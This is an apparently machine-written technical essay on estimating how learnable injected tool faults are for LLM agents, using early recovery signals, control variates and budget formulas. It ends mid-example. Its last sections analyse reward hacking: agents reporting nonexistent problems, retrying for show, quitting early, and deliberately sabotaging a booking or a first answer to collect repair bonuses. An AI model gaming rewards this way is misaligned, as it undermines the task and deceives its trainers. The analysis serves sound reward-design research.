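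Differences between models explain some of the remaining association. The ordinary Claude model noticed 88.2% of faults and recovered from 68.3%, whereas the Qwen reasoning model noticed 67.5% and recovered from 44.2%. But two clean runs of that Qwen model ended in the same state only 41.7% of the time, so its low recovery rate mostly reflects inconsistency present even without a fault. When Kraishan also held the model fixed, the odds ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer significant (p = 0.098). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.95 to 1.74, which includes both no association and a moderate one. The estimate of 1.29 is more relevant to a trainer, who scores faults for a single agent.

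Converting the odds ratio into a correlation shows how weak the signal is. For silent faults, agents noticed 58.8% and recovered from 60.4%. At those rates, an odds ratio of 1.51 means recovery in about 64.5% of runs that noticed and 54.6% of runs that didn't:

correlation = (0.645 - 0.546) × √(0.588 × 0.412 / (0.604 × 0.396)) ≈ 0.10

This is only an illustration, because 1.51 is an estimate across all four faults. Noticing would then account for about 1% of the variation in recovery. The lower odds ratio of 1.29 gives a correlation of about 0.06. An odds ratio of 1.51 gives about the same correlation at the rates for timeouts, where almost every agent notices the fault, so the signal hardly varies.

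Noticing could be more valuable than these figures suggest. Kraishan's end-state measure of recovery doesn't capture a wrong fare that the agent only reports to the family, and noticing should help most with that kind of error. Randomness in the clean runs also weakens any correlation with recovery. Because the clean run used for comparison may have failed the task, these trials don't directly test whether noticing predicts final success.

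The comparison of reasoning and ordinary models gives another reason to doubt single signals. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but noticed fewer faults, so a trainer judging robustness would prefer them on the first measure and the ordinary models on the second. Recovery gives no clear reason to prefer either, since the reasoning models' rate was only 2.4 points lower, with a 95% interval from 9.3 points lower to 4.5 points higher.

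### Improving the next action and watching the result

Experiments that change the agent's early response are more informative than correlations. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) built software that repeats a tool's error in a new message and adds advice, such as retrying the call or stopping to tell the user. In controlled tests, this improved the next action for most models.

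The software's effect on final results depended on the tasks. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with broken tools, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On Kraishan's 24 tasks, the changes were -1.1 and +0.5 points, both indistinguishable from zero.

Most of the ToolMaze gain came from temporary errors, which a retry was often enough to fix. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change the final state in Kraishan's tasks, because they involve several user requests. Those tasks also left less room for improvement, because timeouts had barely changed the end state in Kraishan's own trials, and the new software gave no advice about missing tools, the one fault that clearly had changed it. ToolMaze also counts a run as passed if the agent stops after a permanent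 error, so part of its score measures how the agent responds to the error.

Woo and colleagues also compared two ways of restating the error, one that kept the failed call in the conversation and one that deleted it. Keeping it raised the rate of correct next actions by 3.9 points in a group of smaller models and 5.3 points in a group of larger ones. Task completion rose by 4.2 points in the smaller models but only 0.4 in the larger ones. Because similar gains in correct next actions came with such different gains in completion, a trainer can't assume that a relationship between early recovery and final success found in one model holds for another.

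### Evidence from complete and partial runs

Agents that recover from all their errors succeed more often. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 727 computer-use and web runs in which agents made their own mistakes, without injected faults. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none, so partial recovery helped little.

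Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because an error still unresolved at the end may be why the run failed. The gap may also reflect differences between the four models and in task difficulty. The timing of recoveries gives more support for using a short window, since the median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three on the web, although the slowest took 78.

Good individual steps don't guarantee success either. In the function-calling runs that Fan and colleagues labelled, 91.8% of steps in successful runs were correct, but so were 64.3% of steps in failed ones. More activity isn't necessarily a good sign. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, found a weak negative correlation (-0.18) between how often agents used tools and whether they succeeded.

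Studies of partial runs differ on how early the result becomes predictable. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents doing web research to state their confidence after every step. At the end of a run, confidence separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.85, where 0.50 is chance. Halfway through, none of the uncertainty measures they tested, including confidence, exceeded 0.60.

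The paper's explanation is that agents change direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one such change. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change, and five steps after it had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. If an agent that books holidays also changes direction, call 10 may belong to a plan it later abandons.

Actions and tool results seem more informative than stated confidence. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained classifiers to separate successful from failed runs of the same task, which rules out task difficulty as an explanation. The best classifier for each model reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.95 on the benchmark that Kraishan's tasks come from. These scores are for complete runs without injected faults, so they probably overstate what a trainer could learn by call 10.

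*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) predicted results from unfinished runs, using features such as error types, repeated actions and the time since the last edit. On a software-repair benchmark, the method stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted their results with 95% accuracy. The resulting ranking of 16 agents had a correlation of 0.991 with the true one. But the other 65% of runs continued to the end, so the ranking is based mostly on actual results. The method can also delay a prediction until confidence is high, whereas a fault score based on calls 6 to 10 needs a prediction for every run.

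None of these studies shows that early recovery can rank injected faults, so the trainer has to test that on the agent and faults in question.

### A validation procedure

Suppose the 200 candidate faults in the booking task fall into five kinds, such as timeouts and wrong values. The trainer picks four faults of each kind at random and runs 40 episodes with each fault to the end, for 800 episodes in total. In each episode, the trainer records the recovery signals at call 10 and the result at call 60.

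Spreading the same 800 episodes over all 200 faults would give only four per fault, too few to test a ranking. At a success rate of one half, four episodes give a standard error of 0.25. If true success rates vary between faults with a standard deviation of 0.15, even a perfect predictor would correlate at only about 0.51 with the measured rates. With 40 episodes per fault, that correlation would rise to 0.88.

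If the trainer cannot finish every short run, it should choose at random which ones to continue. Finishing only the promising runs would overstate the success rate, both with and without a repair.

The trainer then fits the index on some of the faults and checks it on the others:

| Check | Comparison | What failure looks like | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a fault | Runs with and without the signal, for the same fault, task and agent | Both groups succeed equally often | Drop the signal |
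| Between faults | Runs with the same signals under different faults | Unrepaired runs nearly always fail under one fault and usually succeed under another | Add the missing signal, or fit each kind of fault separately |
| By model | The first two checks within each model | The association appears only when models are pooled | Fit each model separately |
| Calibration | Predicted and actual success rates | Runs with a predicted rate of 70% succeed 50% of the time | Recalibrate, then test on new runs |
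| Rank order | Predicted and measured learnability across faults | The ranking is no better than one based on clean success rates | Measure success directly |
| After an update | All of the above on runs of the new agent | The old index no longer fits | Refit it |

A small sample can make a weak signal look useless or an unreliable ranking look good. With 160 episodes for each kind of fault, a within-fault correlation has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.16. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 at the usual significance level and power takes about 780 episodes, so the trainer would have to pool all five kinds while still comparing runs only within the same fault. An observed rank correlation of 0.80 across 20 faults is compatible with a true value from about 0.55 to 0.92.

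Calibration matters even if the trainer only wants to rank faults by learnability, because learnability peaks at a success rate of 0.5. Suppose three faults have true success rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the index overestimates each by 0.2. The index still ranks the success rates correctly. But true learnability is 0.21, 0.25 and 0.16, while predicted learnability is 0.25, 0.21 and 0, so the index ranks the first fault as the most learnable when it should be the second.

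Two studies tested how well predictors transfer to a new agent. When Gill and colleagues trained their predictor on one model's runs, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.89 on new tasks with the same model and averaged about 0.80 with other models. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) applied the EarlyEval design to agents left out of training. Calibration usually differed little between agents, but two errors persisted that an average over all agents would have hidden. Predicted success exceeded actual success by about 14 points for GPT-5-mini, and predicted failure exceeded actual failure by about 11 points for Claude Opus 4.6.

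Training on faults changes the behaviour that the index relies on, even though an updated agent may differ less from its predecessor than two separate models differ from each other. For example, once the agent has learned to retry every timeout, retrying no longer distinguishes good runs from bad ones. The trainer should therefore repeat the checks on newly completed episodes after each substantial round of training.

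A signal that fails the surrogacy condition can still be useful if the trainer completes a random sample of runs for each fault. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine a few true results with many cheap measurements within each subgroup. With one subgroup per fault, their estimate becomes

success rate = actual rate in completed runs - β × (average index in completed runs - average index in all runs)

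Suppose the trainer makes 100 short runs under one fault and completes 20 of them. The completed runs succeed 45% of the time. Their average index is 0.56, compared with 0.50 for all 100, so they are slightly luckier than average. With β = 1, subtracting the difference of 0.06 from 0.45 gives a corrected success rate of 39%.

The data determine β, which shrinks towards zero when the index doesn't predict success, leaving the 45% unchanged. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) prove in *Predictions as Surrogates* that, in large samples, a related method is at least as precise as using the completed runs alone, even if the predictions are poor. The drawback is that every fault, including the 180 that the trainer left out of the validation sample, needs some complete episodes.

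## Calculating how many rollouts the signals save

A trainer can use short runs in two ways. The first is to stop every run after the recovery window and predict the success rate from the repair rate. In the example below, this saves about 90% of the compute, but the prediction can be wrong. The second is to finish a random sample of the runs and use the unfinished ones to make the sample's estimate of the success rate more precise. This saves about 10% in the same example, and the estimate is correct on average.

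In this invented example, the trainer injects a fault at call 5 of the 60-call booking task. It stops short runs at call 12, slightly later than before, to give the agent time to complete a repair, so each short run uses a fifth of the tool calls in a full episode. The agent repairs the damage in half the runs. It books the holiday in 80% of the repaired runs and 10% of the others, so its overall success rate is 0.45. Estimating that rate to within ±0.10 from complete episodes alone takes about 96 episodes, or 5,760 tool calls.

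### Stopping every run

Let s₁ and s₀ again be the success rates in runs with and without a repair, but now pooled over many faults in a validation sample of complete episodes. For a new fault, the trainer records only the repair rate and calculates

predicted success = s₀ + (s₁ - s₀) × repair rate

Here that gives 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the trainer treats s₁ and s₀ as known, only the repair rate varies by chance, so with m short runs

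variance = (s₁ - s₀)² × repair rate × (1 - repair rate) / m = 0.1225/m

The success rate over n complete episodes has a variance of p(1-p)/n, or 0.2475/n. This is about twice the variance of the estimate from n short runs, because it also includes chance variation after call 12, where the short runs stop. So 48 short runs give the same margin of error as 96 complete episodes. They take 576 calls, 90% fewer than the complete episodes.

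For all 200 candidate faults, the number of calls falls from 1.15 million to about 115,000. The validation sample described in the previous section adds 800 complete episodes, or 48,000 calls, which brings the saving down to 86%.

### The price of a wrong conversion

The calculation assumes that the pooled rates hold for the new fault, which is the surrogacy condition in another form. Suppose unrepaired runs succeed 40% of the time under a different fault, instead of 10%. With half the runs repaired, true success is 0.60, but the prediction is still 0.45. Adding more short runs narrows the margin of error around 0.45 but doesn't move the estimate closer to 0.60.

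Mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, puts this error on the same scale as chance. Take a fault with a true success rate of 0.5, a bias of 0.15 and a short-run variance of 0.12/n:

short runs: 0.15² + 0.12/n = 0.0225 + 0.12/n

complete episodes: 0.25/n

The two methods are equally accurate at n = 0.13/0.0225, or about 5.8 runs. Above that, complete episodes are more accurate than the same number of short runs. For the same compute, the trainer gets five short runs for each complete episode, so complete episodes are more accurate only when there are more than about ten of them.

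The conversion can therefore still suit a rough first screen. Forty short runs take as much compute as eight complete episodes and give a typical error of about 0.16, compared with 0.18 for the complete episodes. But if the trainer wants an estimate within 0.10 of the true value, no number of short runs will be enough.

Learnability, p(1-p), changes little near its peak, so the error in the estimated success rate matters more for faults far from the peak. For example, mistaking a success rate of 0.80 for 0.95 lowers the calculated learnability from 0.16 to 0.05.

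A useless signal can also produce very stable estimates. Let r be the correlation between the signal and final success (not the share of runs with a repair, as in the earlier scoring rules). *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses r², the share of the variance in final results that the signal explains, to plan sample sizes. In the example, r² is 0.1225/0.2475, or 0.495. If a short run takes a fraction c of the compute of a complete episode, stopping every run early takes r² × c times as much compute as running complete episodes to reach the same variance. Here that is 0.495 × 0.2, or about 0.10, which again gives a 90% saving.

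With r = 0.1, the same formula gives 0.002, an apparent saving of 99.8%. But at such a low correlation, s₁ and s₀ are close together, so the method predicts nearly the same success rate for every fault and can't rank them. A surrogate's usefulness depends on how well it tracks measured success, however little its estimates vary.

### Finishing a random sample

The previous section gave a formula that combines complete and short runs. With repair as the signal, it becomes

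success rate = actual rate in completed runs - β × (repair rate in completed runs - repair rate in all runs)

Statisticians call this use of a signal a control variate. If the trainer chooses at random which runs to finish, the two repair rates are equal on average, so the correction averages zero and the estimate is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. The trainer can therefore take β from the pooled rates. If those rates are wrong for this fault, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

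To see how precise it is, split each run's result into the part that repair predicts and a remainder:

result = s₀ + (s₁ - s₀) × repair + remainder

In this equation, s₀ and s₁ are the fault's own success rates, repair is 1 or 0, and the remainder averages zero and is uncorrelated with repair. If β = s₁ - s₀, the repair rate in the completed runs cancels out of the estimate, which leaves

s₀ + (s₁ - s₀) × repair rate in all runs + average remainder in completed runs

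With N runs in total, of which n are complete, the variance is

p(1-p) × [ r²/N + (1-r²)/n ]

The short runs reduce only the first term. The signal doesn't predict a fraction 1-r² of the variance, and only averaging over complete episodes reduces that part.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derived a formula for the same problem in robotics, where real-world tests are expensive and simulated ones are cheap. With n paired tests and k tests in simulation only, they prove that the best achievable variance is

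(1/n) × [ 1 - r² × k/(k+n) ] × variance of one real result

Substituting k = N - n and multiplying the 1/n through gives 1/n - r²/n + r²/N inside the brackets, which matches the formula above. Their best weight, k/(k+n) times s₁ - s₀, looks different because they compare the paired tests with the simulation-only tests instead of with all tests. The smaller weight gives the same estimate.

A trainer who confuses the two versions can lose the whole benefit. If the trainer compares completed runs with unfinished ones and still uses the full weight of 0.7, even the best mixture in the booking example takes 5% more compute than complete episodes alone.

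In Luo and colleagues' results, the variance fell far more when simulation and real tests were strongly correlated. For the distance between a self-driving car and the nearest vehicle at intersections, simulation and road tests had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance fell by 82.9%. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. A learned correction raised the robot's correlation to 0.62, but fitting it used 50 of the 200 real tests, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

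### When short runs pay for themselves

Luo and colleagues count only the expensive tests. Short agent runs aren't free, so the trainer has to divide the budget between short and complete runs. If a complete episode costs 1 and a short run costs c, the total is

n + c(N - n) = (1-c)n + cN

For a given variance, the cheapest mixture has

N/n = √[ r²(1-c) / ((1-r²)c) ]

and its cost relative to complete episodes alone is

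( √((1-r²)(1-c)) + √(r²c) )²

*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) derives a budget rule of the same form, a squared sum of two square roots. Its labelled and unlabelled samples are separate, so the first term contains the full cost of a label instead of 1-c.

In the booking example, r² = 0.495 and c = 0.2, so the trainer needs (0.636 + 0.315)², or 0.90, times as many calls. The best ratio of all runs to completed ones is about 2, so the trainer would finish 72 runs and stop another 70 at call 12, using 5,160 calls instead of 5,760. Even a correlation of 0.70 leaves half the variance unexplained, and only complete episodes can reduce that half.

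The table shows the largest possible saving for other correlations and costs:

| Correlation with success | Short run is free | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | None | None | None |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1% | None | None |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9% | Under 1% | None |
| 0.7 | 49% | 27% | 9% | None |
| 0.9 | 81% | 61% | 37% | 11% |

Short runs give a saving only if r² exceeds c. At c = 0.2, that requires a correlation above 0.45. Below the threshold the actual saving is zero, but the cost formula still gives a number less than 1. For r = 0.1 and c = 0.2, it suggests a saving of 13%, but this requires N/n = 0.2, which is impossible because the total number of runs, N, can't be smaller than the number of completed runs, n.

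Noticing is far below the threshold. Kraishan's odds ratio corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10, as calculated in the previous section, so a short run would have to use less than 1% of an episode's calls to be worthwhile, which is less than one call in a 60-call task.

### Measuring the cost and the correlation

Counting calls probably overstates the share of computation a short run uses. Agents usually send the whole conversation back to the model at every call, so later calls process more text. If each call adds the same amount of text and the model reprocesses the whole conversation each time, the first 12 of 60 calls use about 4% of the input tokens. With c = 0.04, the saving in the booking example rises from 10% to 30%. The difference between the share of calls and the share of computation is smaller when software reuses earlier computation. When Shi and colleagues stopped coding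 agents early, they avoided 26% of the steps, 33% of the input tokens and 29% of the output tokens.

The money saved varies even more. Shi and colleagues list the cost of running agents on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks, as $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with Claude 5, or $0.74 and $7.91 per task. At those prices, a 10% saving on 19,200 episodes is worth about $1,400 with GPT-5.5 or $15,000 with Claude 5.

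The trainer also has to choose when to stop each run. Stopping later raises the correlation but uses more calls. If the correlation were 0.5 at call 8, 0.7 at call 12 and 0.9 at call 30, the savings in calls would be 2%, 9% and 11%. Stopping at call 30 would therefore do about as well as stopping at call 12, even though it shortens each run much less. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) divides a budget among several proxies that differ in accuracy and in how much of the budget they use. Its method relies on proxies that use little when the budget is small, and moves to more accurate ones that use more as the budget grows. A trainer could apply this to faults by stopping some runs at call 8 and others at call 30.

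The correlation is hard to measure from a few runs. With 20 complete episodes and an observed correlation of 0.70, the 95% interval is about 0.37 to 0.87. That range includes correlations too low for short runs to save anything at c = 0.2, and others high enough to save about a third. The validation sample gives a better estimate if the trainer calculates the correlation within each fault before averaging.

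For a trainer who already adjusts for task difficulty, only the correlation within tasks matters. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a related estimator that extra signals reduce the variance if they carry information about the result beyond what the question contains.

Estimating β from the same few episodes adds error. Ji and colleagues' guarantee that poor predictions do no harm applies to large samples. For small samples, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, with normally distributed data and unlimited signal measurements, the correlation between the signal and the true result has to exceed 1/√(n-2), or the combined estimate is worse than the n true results alone. The threshold is 0.41 with 8 complete episodes, 0.24 with 20 and 0.12 with 72. Yes-or-no results aren't normally distributed, so these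 numbers are only a guide.

Mani and colleagues also found that choosing β from the same results used to calculate the estimate introduces a bias and can make the reported margin too narrow. The trainer can remove the bias by splitting the completed runs in half and applying the β chosen on each half to the other, but this raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2-2), or 0.35 with 20 episodes. Taking β from other faults avoids both problems, so the pooled rates are worth keeping even if the trainer doesn't trust them as a conversion.

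Results from earlier versions of the agent can help in the same way. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) evaluated a new driving policy with only 200 paired results from that policy. They trained a predictor on 1,000 paired results from each of five earlier policies, adapted it to the new one, and applied it to 257 more scenarios whose outcomes they had not measured. The variance was 38.4% lower than with the 200 results alone.

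The estimate remains unbiased because the old data are used only to train the predictor. Every run in the estimate comes from the target situation, and no run is scored by a predictor trained on its own result. For faults, old episodes can similarly help fit the index, but every run in the formula must use the current agent and the fault in question.

### Stopping only the predictable runs

A trainer can stop a run once its result looks clear and let the others finish, instead of cutting every short run at call 12. Shi and colleagues' method saved 13% to 26% of steps on three benchmarks, and 89% to 97% of its early predictions were correct. On the software-repair benchmark, where it saved the most, each agent's measured success rate shifted by 1.1 percentage points on average. The method learned from more than 21,000 completed runs by other agents on the same benchmarks. A trainer can get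 such runs from a public leaderboard, but would have to generate them for newly invented faults.

Gill and colleagues trained a version of their predictor on partial runs and stopped a run when the predicted chance of success or failure exceeded 90%. On a customer-service benchmark, this ended 45% of runs early, with 84% of the predictions correct, and saved 20% of steps. On the function-calling benchmark, it ended 37% of runs early, with 90% correct, and saved 16% of steps. Wrong predictions therefore affected about 7% of all runs on the first benchmark and 4% on the second. If they all erred in the same direction, the measured success rate would be off by that much. A trainer can correct for this by finishing a random share of the stopped runs.

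Stopping only likely failures makes the error easier to control. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from the model's internal activations, beginning with the first round of interaction. Its stopping rules are set so that a chosen share of the runs that would have succeeded, such as 90%, pass every check. At 90%, checking at several rounds saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much compute as the best single check.

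If the predictor keeps exactly 90% of successful runs, a true success rate of 0.45 is measured as 0.405, and dividing by 0.9 recovers it. This correction works only if the 90% holds for the fault being tested. A predictor trained on clean runs might wrongly predict failure when an agent struggles after a timeout and then recovers.

### What a process reward model has to earn back

Reading the repair from the booking service takes almost no compute, whereas a process reward model needs compute for training and for every run it scores.

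Labels from sampled continuations take the most compute. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) collects them from every prefix of a set of seed solutions to mathematics problems. In a 60-call booking, sampling one continuation from each unfinished prefix takes 59 + 58 + ... + 1, or 1,770 calls. Sampling sixteen from each takes 28,320 calls per run, as many as 472 complete episodes. Labelling only calls 5 to 12, again with sixteen continuations each, still takes as many calls as about 110 episodes.

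In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider such labels impractical for long tasks. Setlur and colleagues found that, with a small budget, adding seed solutions helped more than adding completions from each prefix.

Temporal-difference labels need only complete runs. Suppose the trainer needs 2,000 of them to train a model. The number of times the trainer must score a fault before the model repays its cost is

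training cost in episodes / (96 × share of cost saved)

| How the trainer uses the model | Episodes saved per fault | Scorings needed to repay 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a random sample, r = 0.70 | 9 | 215 |
| Finishing a random sample, r = 0.90 | 36 | 56 |
| Stopping every run, if the pooled rates hold | 86 | 23 |

If it scored 200 faults once, a model with a correlation of 0.90 would save more episodes than were used to build it, while one with a correlation of 0.70 would fall just short. In this example, however, the repair record already provides a correlation of 0.70, so a fairer test counts only the extra saving. Going from 0.70 to 0.90 saves another 26 episodes per fault, so the model would need about 76 scorings to offset the episodes used to build it. It would need about 3,100 if its labels came from sixteen continuations at calls 5 to 12 on 1,000 runs.

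Rescoring a fault after the agent has changed counts as a separate scoring, so five rounds on 200 faults make 1,000 scorings. But the model may need retraining between rounds, which raises the number of rollouts it has to save to break even. A trainer who has kept complete faulted runs from earlier training can reuse them as labels and may need few new runs.

The compute used to run the model also reduces the saving. If scoring adds the equivalent of three calls to every run, complete or short, the saving at r = 0.90 falls from 37% to 29%.

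The work of estimating the first estimator's pooled rates is also shared across many faults. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which calibrates model judgements against true labels that are harder to obtain, finds that the best ratio of true labels to model judgements grows with the square root of the number of systems compared. By that rule, scoring 200 faults instead of one justifies a validation sample about 14 times as large.

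In the paper's experiment, which used 50 true labels for 1,000 prompts, about 90% of the uncertainty came from the calibration. The most precise split would have had about 17% true labels instead of 5%. Even so, the 5% sample ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. A small validation sample might also be enough for a trainer who only wants to rank faults, but only if the same conversion holds for every fault.

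### Faster training is a different saving

Step-level scores can also shorten training, and the published gains are larger than the 10% calculated above. Setlur and colleagues rewarded mathematics models for progress at each step, measured as the change in a separate model's chance of success. They used a separate model because using the trained model's own chance gives the same update as rewarding the final answer. Training reached a given accuracy with five to six times fewer samples than training on final answers alone, and final accuracy was more than 6% higher. The comparison is by training iteration, so it leaves out the solutions sampled to train the scorer.

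Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid training a scorer. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model calculates how probable the correct answer has become. If d is the average negative log-probability of that answer plus a small constant, then

credit for a call = log( d before the call / d after it )

A search that halves d receives a credit of log 2, and one that adds nothing useful receives zero. Tao and colleagues spread this credit over neighbouring calls and combined it with the reward for the final answer.

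On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long web searches over a fixed set of documents, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 35.6, compared with 30.0 for ordinary GRPO. A 30-billion-parameter agent scored 42.6, compared with 36.4. After 160 training steps, the larger agent did better than the version trained only on final results for 200 steps. Most of these comparisons rest on single training runs, so small differences mean little. The method also needs a short, known answer, as search questions have. A family booking may not have one, because many different itineraries could be correct.

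Neither result reduces the number of rollouts needed to score a fault. Both studies changed the reward and kept the tasks the same, whereas a fault score changes which faults the agent meets. If TRACE's 20% reduction in training steps carried over to a training run of 40,000 episodes, it would save 8,000 episodes. Ranking the 200 faults using complete episodes would still take another 19,200.

Yao and colleagues come closer to using short runs, because they train coding agents on unfinished ones. A judge scores each run at a fixed turn against criteria written for that task. In their experiment, training on unfinished runs used 52.7% fewer tokens than training on complete runs, and the agent solved 51.6% of test problems instead of 49.7%. The token figure excludes the completed runs they had earlier used to derive the criteria.

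The judge's scores put pairs of runs in the same order as the final results only about 60% to 65% of the time. If the scores are roughly normal and half the runs succeed, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 to 0.26. A signal that weak was enough to train on, but it would save nothing when estimating a fault's success rate from a random sample of completed runs unless a short run used less than about 3% to 7% of the resources an episode needs.

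## What happens when the agent is rewarded for recovery steps

An agent gains nothing by changing its recovery signals when they are used only to score faults, but it can gain once the trainer adds them to the reward. An agent that earns 1 for booking the family's holiday, plus a bonus for each recovery step, will learn whatever raises the total. Some of the easiest ways to raise it have nothing to do with coping with broken tools.

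### Reporting problems that don't exist

Suppose the trainer gives a reward of 0.1 each time the agent reports a problem with a tool result. An agent that reports one after each of the 55 calls following the fault receives 5.5, more than five times the reward for the booking. Agents tend to over-report problems even without this reward. In Kraishan's trials, they reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs.

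Paying only for reports of the injected fault isn't enough, because an agent that reports everything also reports that fault. The trainer has to charge for false reports too. If a correct report earns b and a false one costs c, the agent gains by reporting whenever the probability of a fault exceeds

c / (b + c)

If b and c are equal, the agent should report a problem only when a problem is more likely than not. Agents can rarely be sure of a silent fault, so the trainer might prefer a threshold of 25%, which means setting c to a third of b. The charge shouldn't apply to reports of genuine errors from the services, such as failed logins.

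Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) use a penalty of this kind in *Failure makes the agent stronger*. They trained models on short sequences that contain a wrong tool call and its error message. The model has to write a diagnosis and then make the corrected call, and it loses reward if it writes a diagnosis where the reference solution has none. But nearly every training example contains an error, so the model gets little practice at leaving the diagnosis out. The diagnosis also earns reward for resembling a reference text, so a well-worded one can earn some reward even when the new call is wrong.

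### Retrying for show

If an agent receives a bonus of 0.05 for each retry and a reward of 1 for booking a holiday, twenty pointless repeats of a flight search add up to as much reward as the booking. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs or delay the end of a task.

In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues pay nothing for retrying. A completed task earns

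reward = efficiency × repetition factor

efficiency = max(0.3, 1 - 0.02 × number of steps beyond 12)

Failed runs receive the partial credit described earlier. The same repetition penalty applies to completed tasks, so an agent that makes four identical calls gets no reward even if it succeeds.

This formula would need changing for the booking task. Efficiency reaches its minimum at 47 steps, so retries after that do not lower it further. If each call counts as a step, a successful 60-call booking earns 0.3, the same as a failed run that took every required action. Measuring extra length against clean runs of the same task would avoid this. The repetition factor also counts only identical calls, so an agent can avoid it by changing the departure time by a minute. Most of the repetition that Kraishan recorded involved changed arguments.

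Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also needed a KL constraint, which penalises the model for moving away from the behaviour of a reference version. Without it, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations as the repetition rate passed 80%.

With both safeguards, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on unseen retail tasks rose from 20.1% to 26.4% with faulty tools and stayed at about 64% with working tools. A reward mainly for finishing tasks can therefore improve recovery, but it may not explain the whole gain, because the training prompt also advised the agent on when to retry, switch tools or stop.

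### Stopping early

A reward for the share of good steps can also favour agents that protect their score by giving up early.

Paying the agent to stop when a task is impossible creates a similar problem. Let q be the probability that every route is blocked, s the agent's chance of success if one is open, and a the payment for stopping correctly. Stopping earns more than continuing when

q > s / (a + s)

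With a = 1, an agent that succeeds half the time should stop once q exceeds 33%. An agent early in training that succeeds only 10% of the time should stop once q exceeds 9%, so it would give up at the first sign of trouble and never practise the recoveries it needs to learn. Lowering a to 0.3 raises this agent's threshold only to 25%.

For this reason, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues don't reward the agent for stopping. An agent that stops too early on a solvable task loses the reward for completing it. Rules in the prompt and practice on impossible tasks encourage the agent to stop at the right time, so the paper doesn't claim that the agent learned when to stop from the reward.

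### Causing damage in order to repair it

An agent can earn a repair bonus most directly by creating a problem to repair. For example, it could reserve the same seats twice, announce the mistake and cancel the duplicate.

A related exploit has appeared in practice, though in question answering instead of tool use. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, judge that argument and then answer again. The training rewards correcting a flawed first answer, so the model can gain reward by making its first answer worse. The paper says this exploit "has been observed in this codebase", but doesn't say how often or in which runs.

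Abbasloo and Cheng report three checks on their final models:

- **First answers.** Their accuracy did not fall compared with other models at the same stage of training.
- **Copying.** When the reward also paid for judging the challenge correctly, the final answer repeated the challenger's in 39% to 42% of cases. Without any reward for the second answer, the rate was 69%.
- **Format.** Fewer than 2% of answers were malformed, apart from the first answers of one comparison method, so models weren't earning reward through unreadable output.

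According to the paper, a model could pass all three checks and still have the opposite fault, refusing to change its answer when the challenge is right. The reward therefore penalises this refusal separately.

The reward may explain why first answers did not become less accurate. A right first answer and a right final answer each earn 1, and a correct judgment of the challenge earns 0.4. The reward for a right final answer doubles if both the first answer and the challenge were wrong.

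| First answer | Challenge | Final answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 0 + 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 + 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 |

A deliberately wrong first answer can at best match a right one, and only if the model finds the right answer after two wrong ones. All the trained models did this poorly.

The comparison method, SCoRe, gives a much larger incentive to get the first answer wrong and then correct it. In its second stage, each right answer earns 1, and the second attempt also earns ten times the improvement over the first. Two right answers therefore earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11. Even so, when Abbasloo and Cheng trained two models this way, average first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% in one and from 27.0% to 32.9% in the other. Such an incentive therefore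 doesn't always lower first-answer accuracy, at least within 250 training steps and with a first stage that keeps the first attempt close to the original model's.

Some step scorers would also fail to penalise the initial damage. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that labels from sampled continuations can credit a wrong step because a later step corrects it. If the agent always cancels the duplicate seats, reserving them hardly changes its chance of success, so it loses no reward for reserving them and still earns a bonus for cancelling them. To fix this, the paper uses a language model to look for continuations that explicitly correct the step, and counts them as failures when labelling it.

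### The arithmetic of a repair bonus

Assume for now that no faults are injected, and suppose an honest agent books the holiday in 50% of runs. A second agent breaks its own booking and repairs it. This uses up calls and lowers its success rate to 40%, but it collects 0.6 in repair bonuses in every run.

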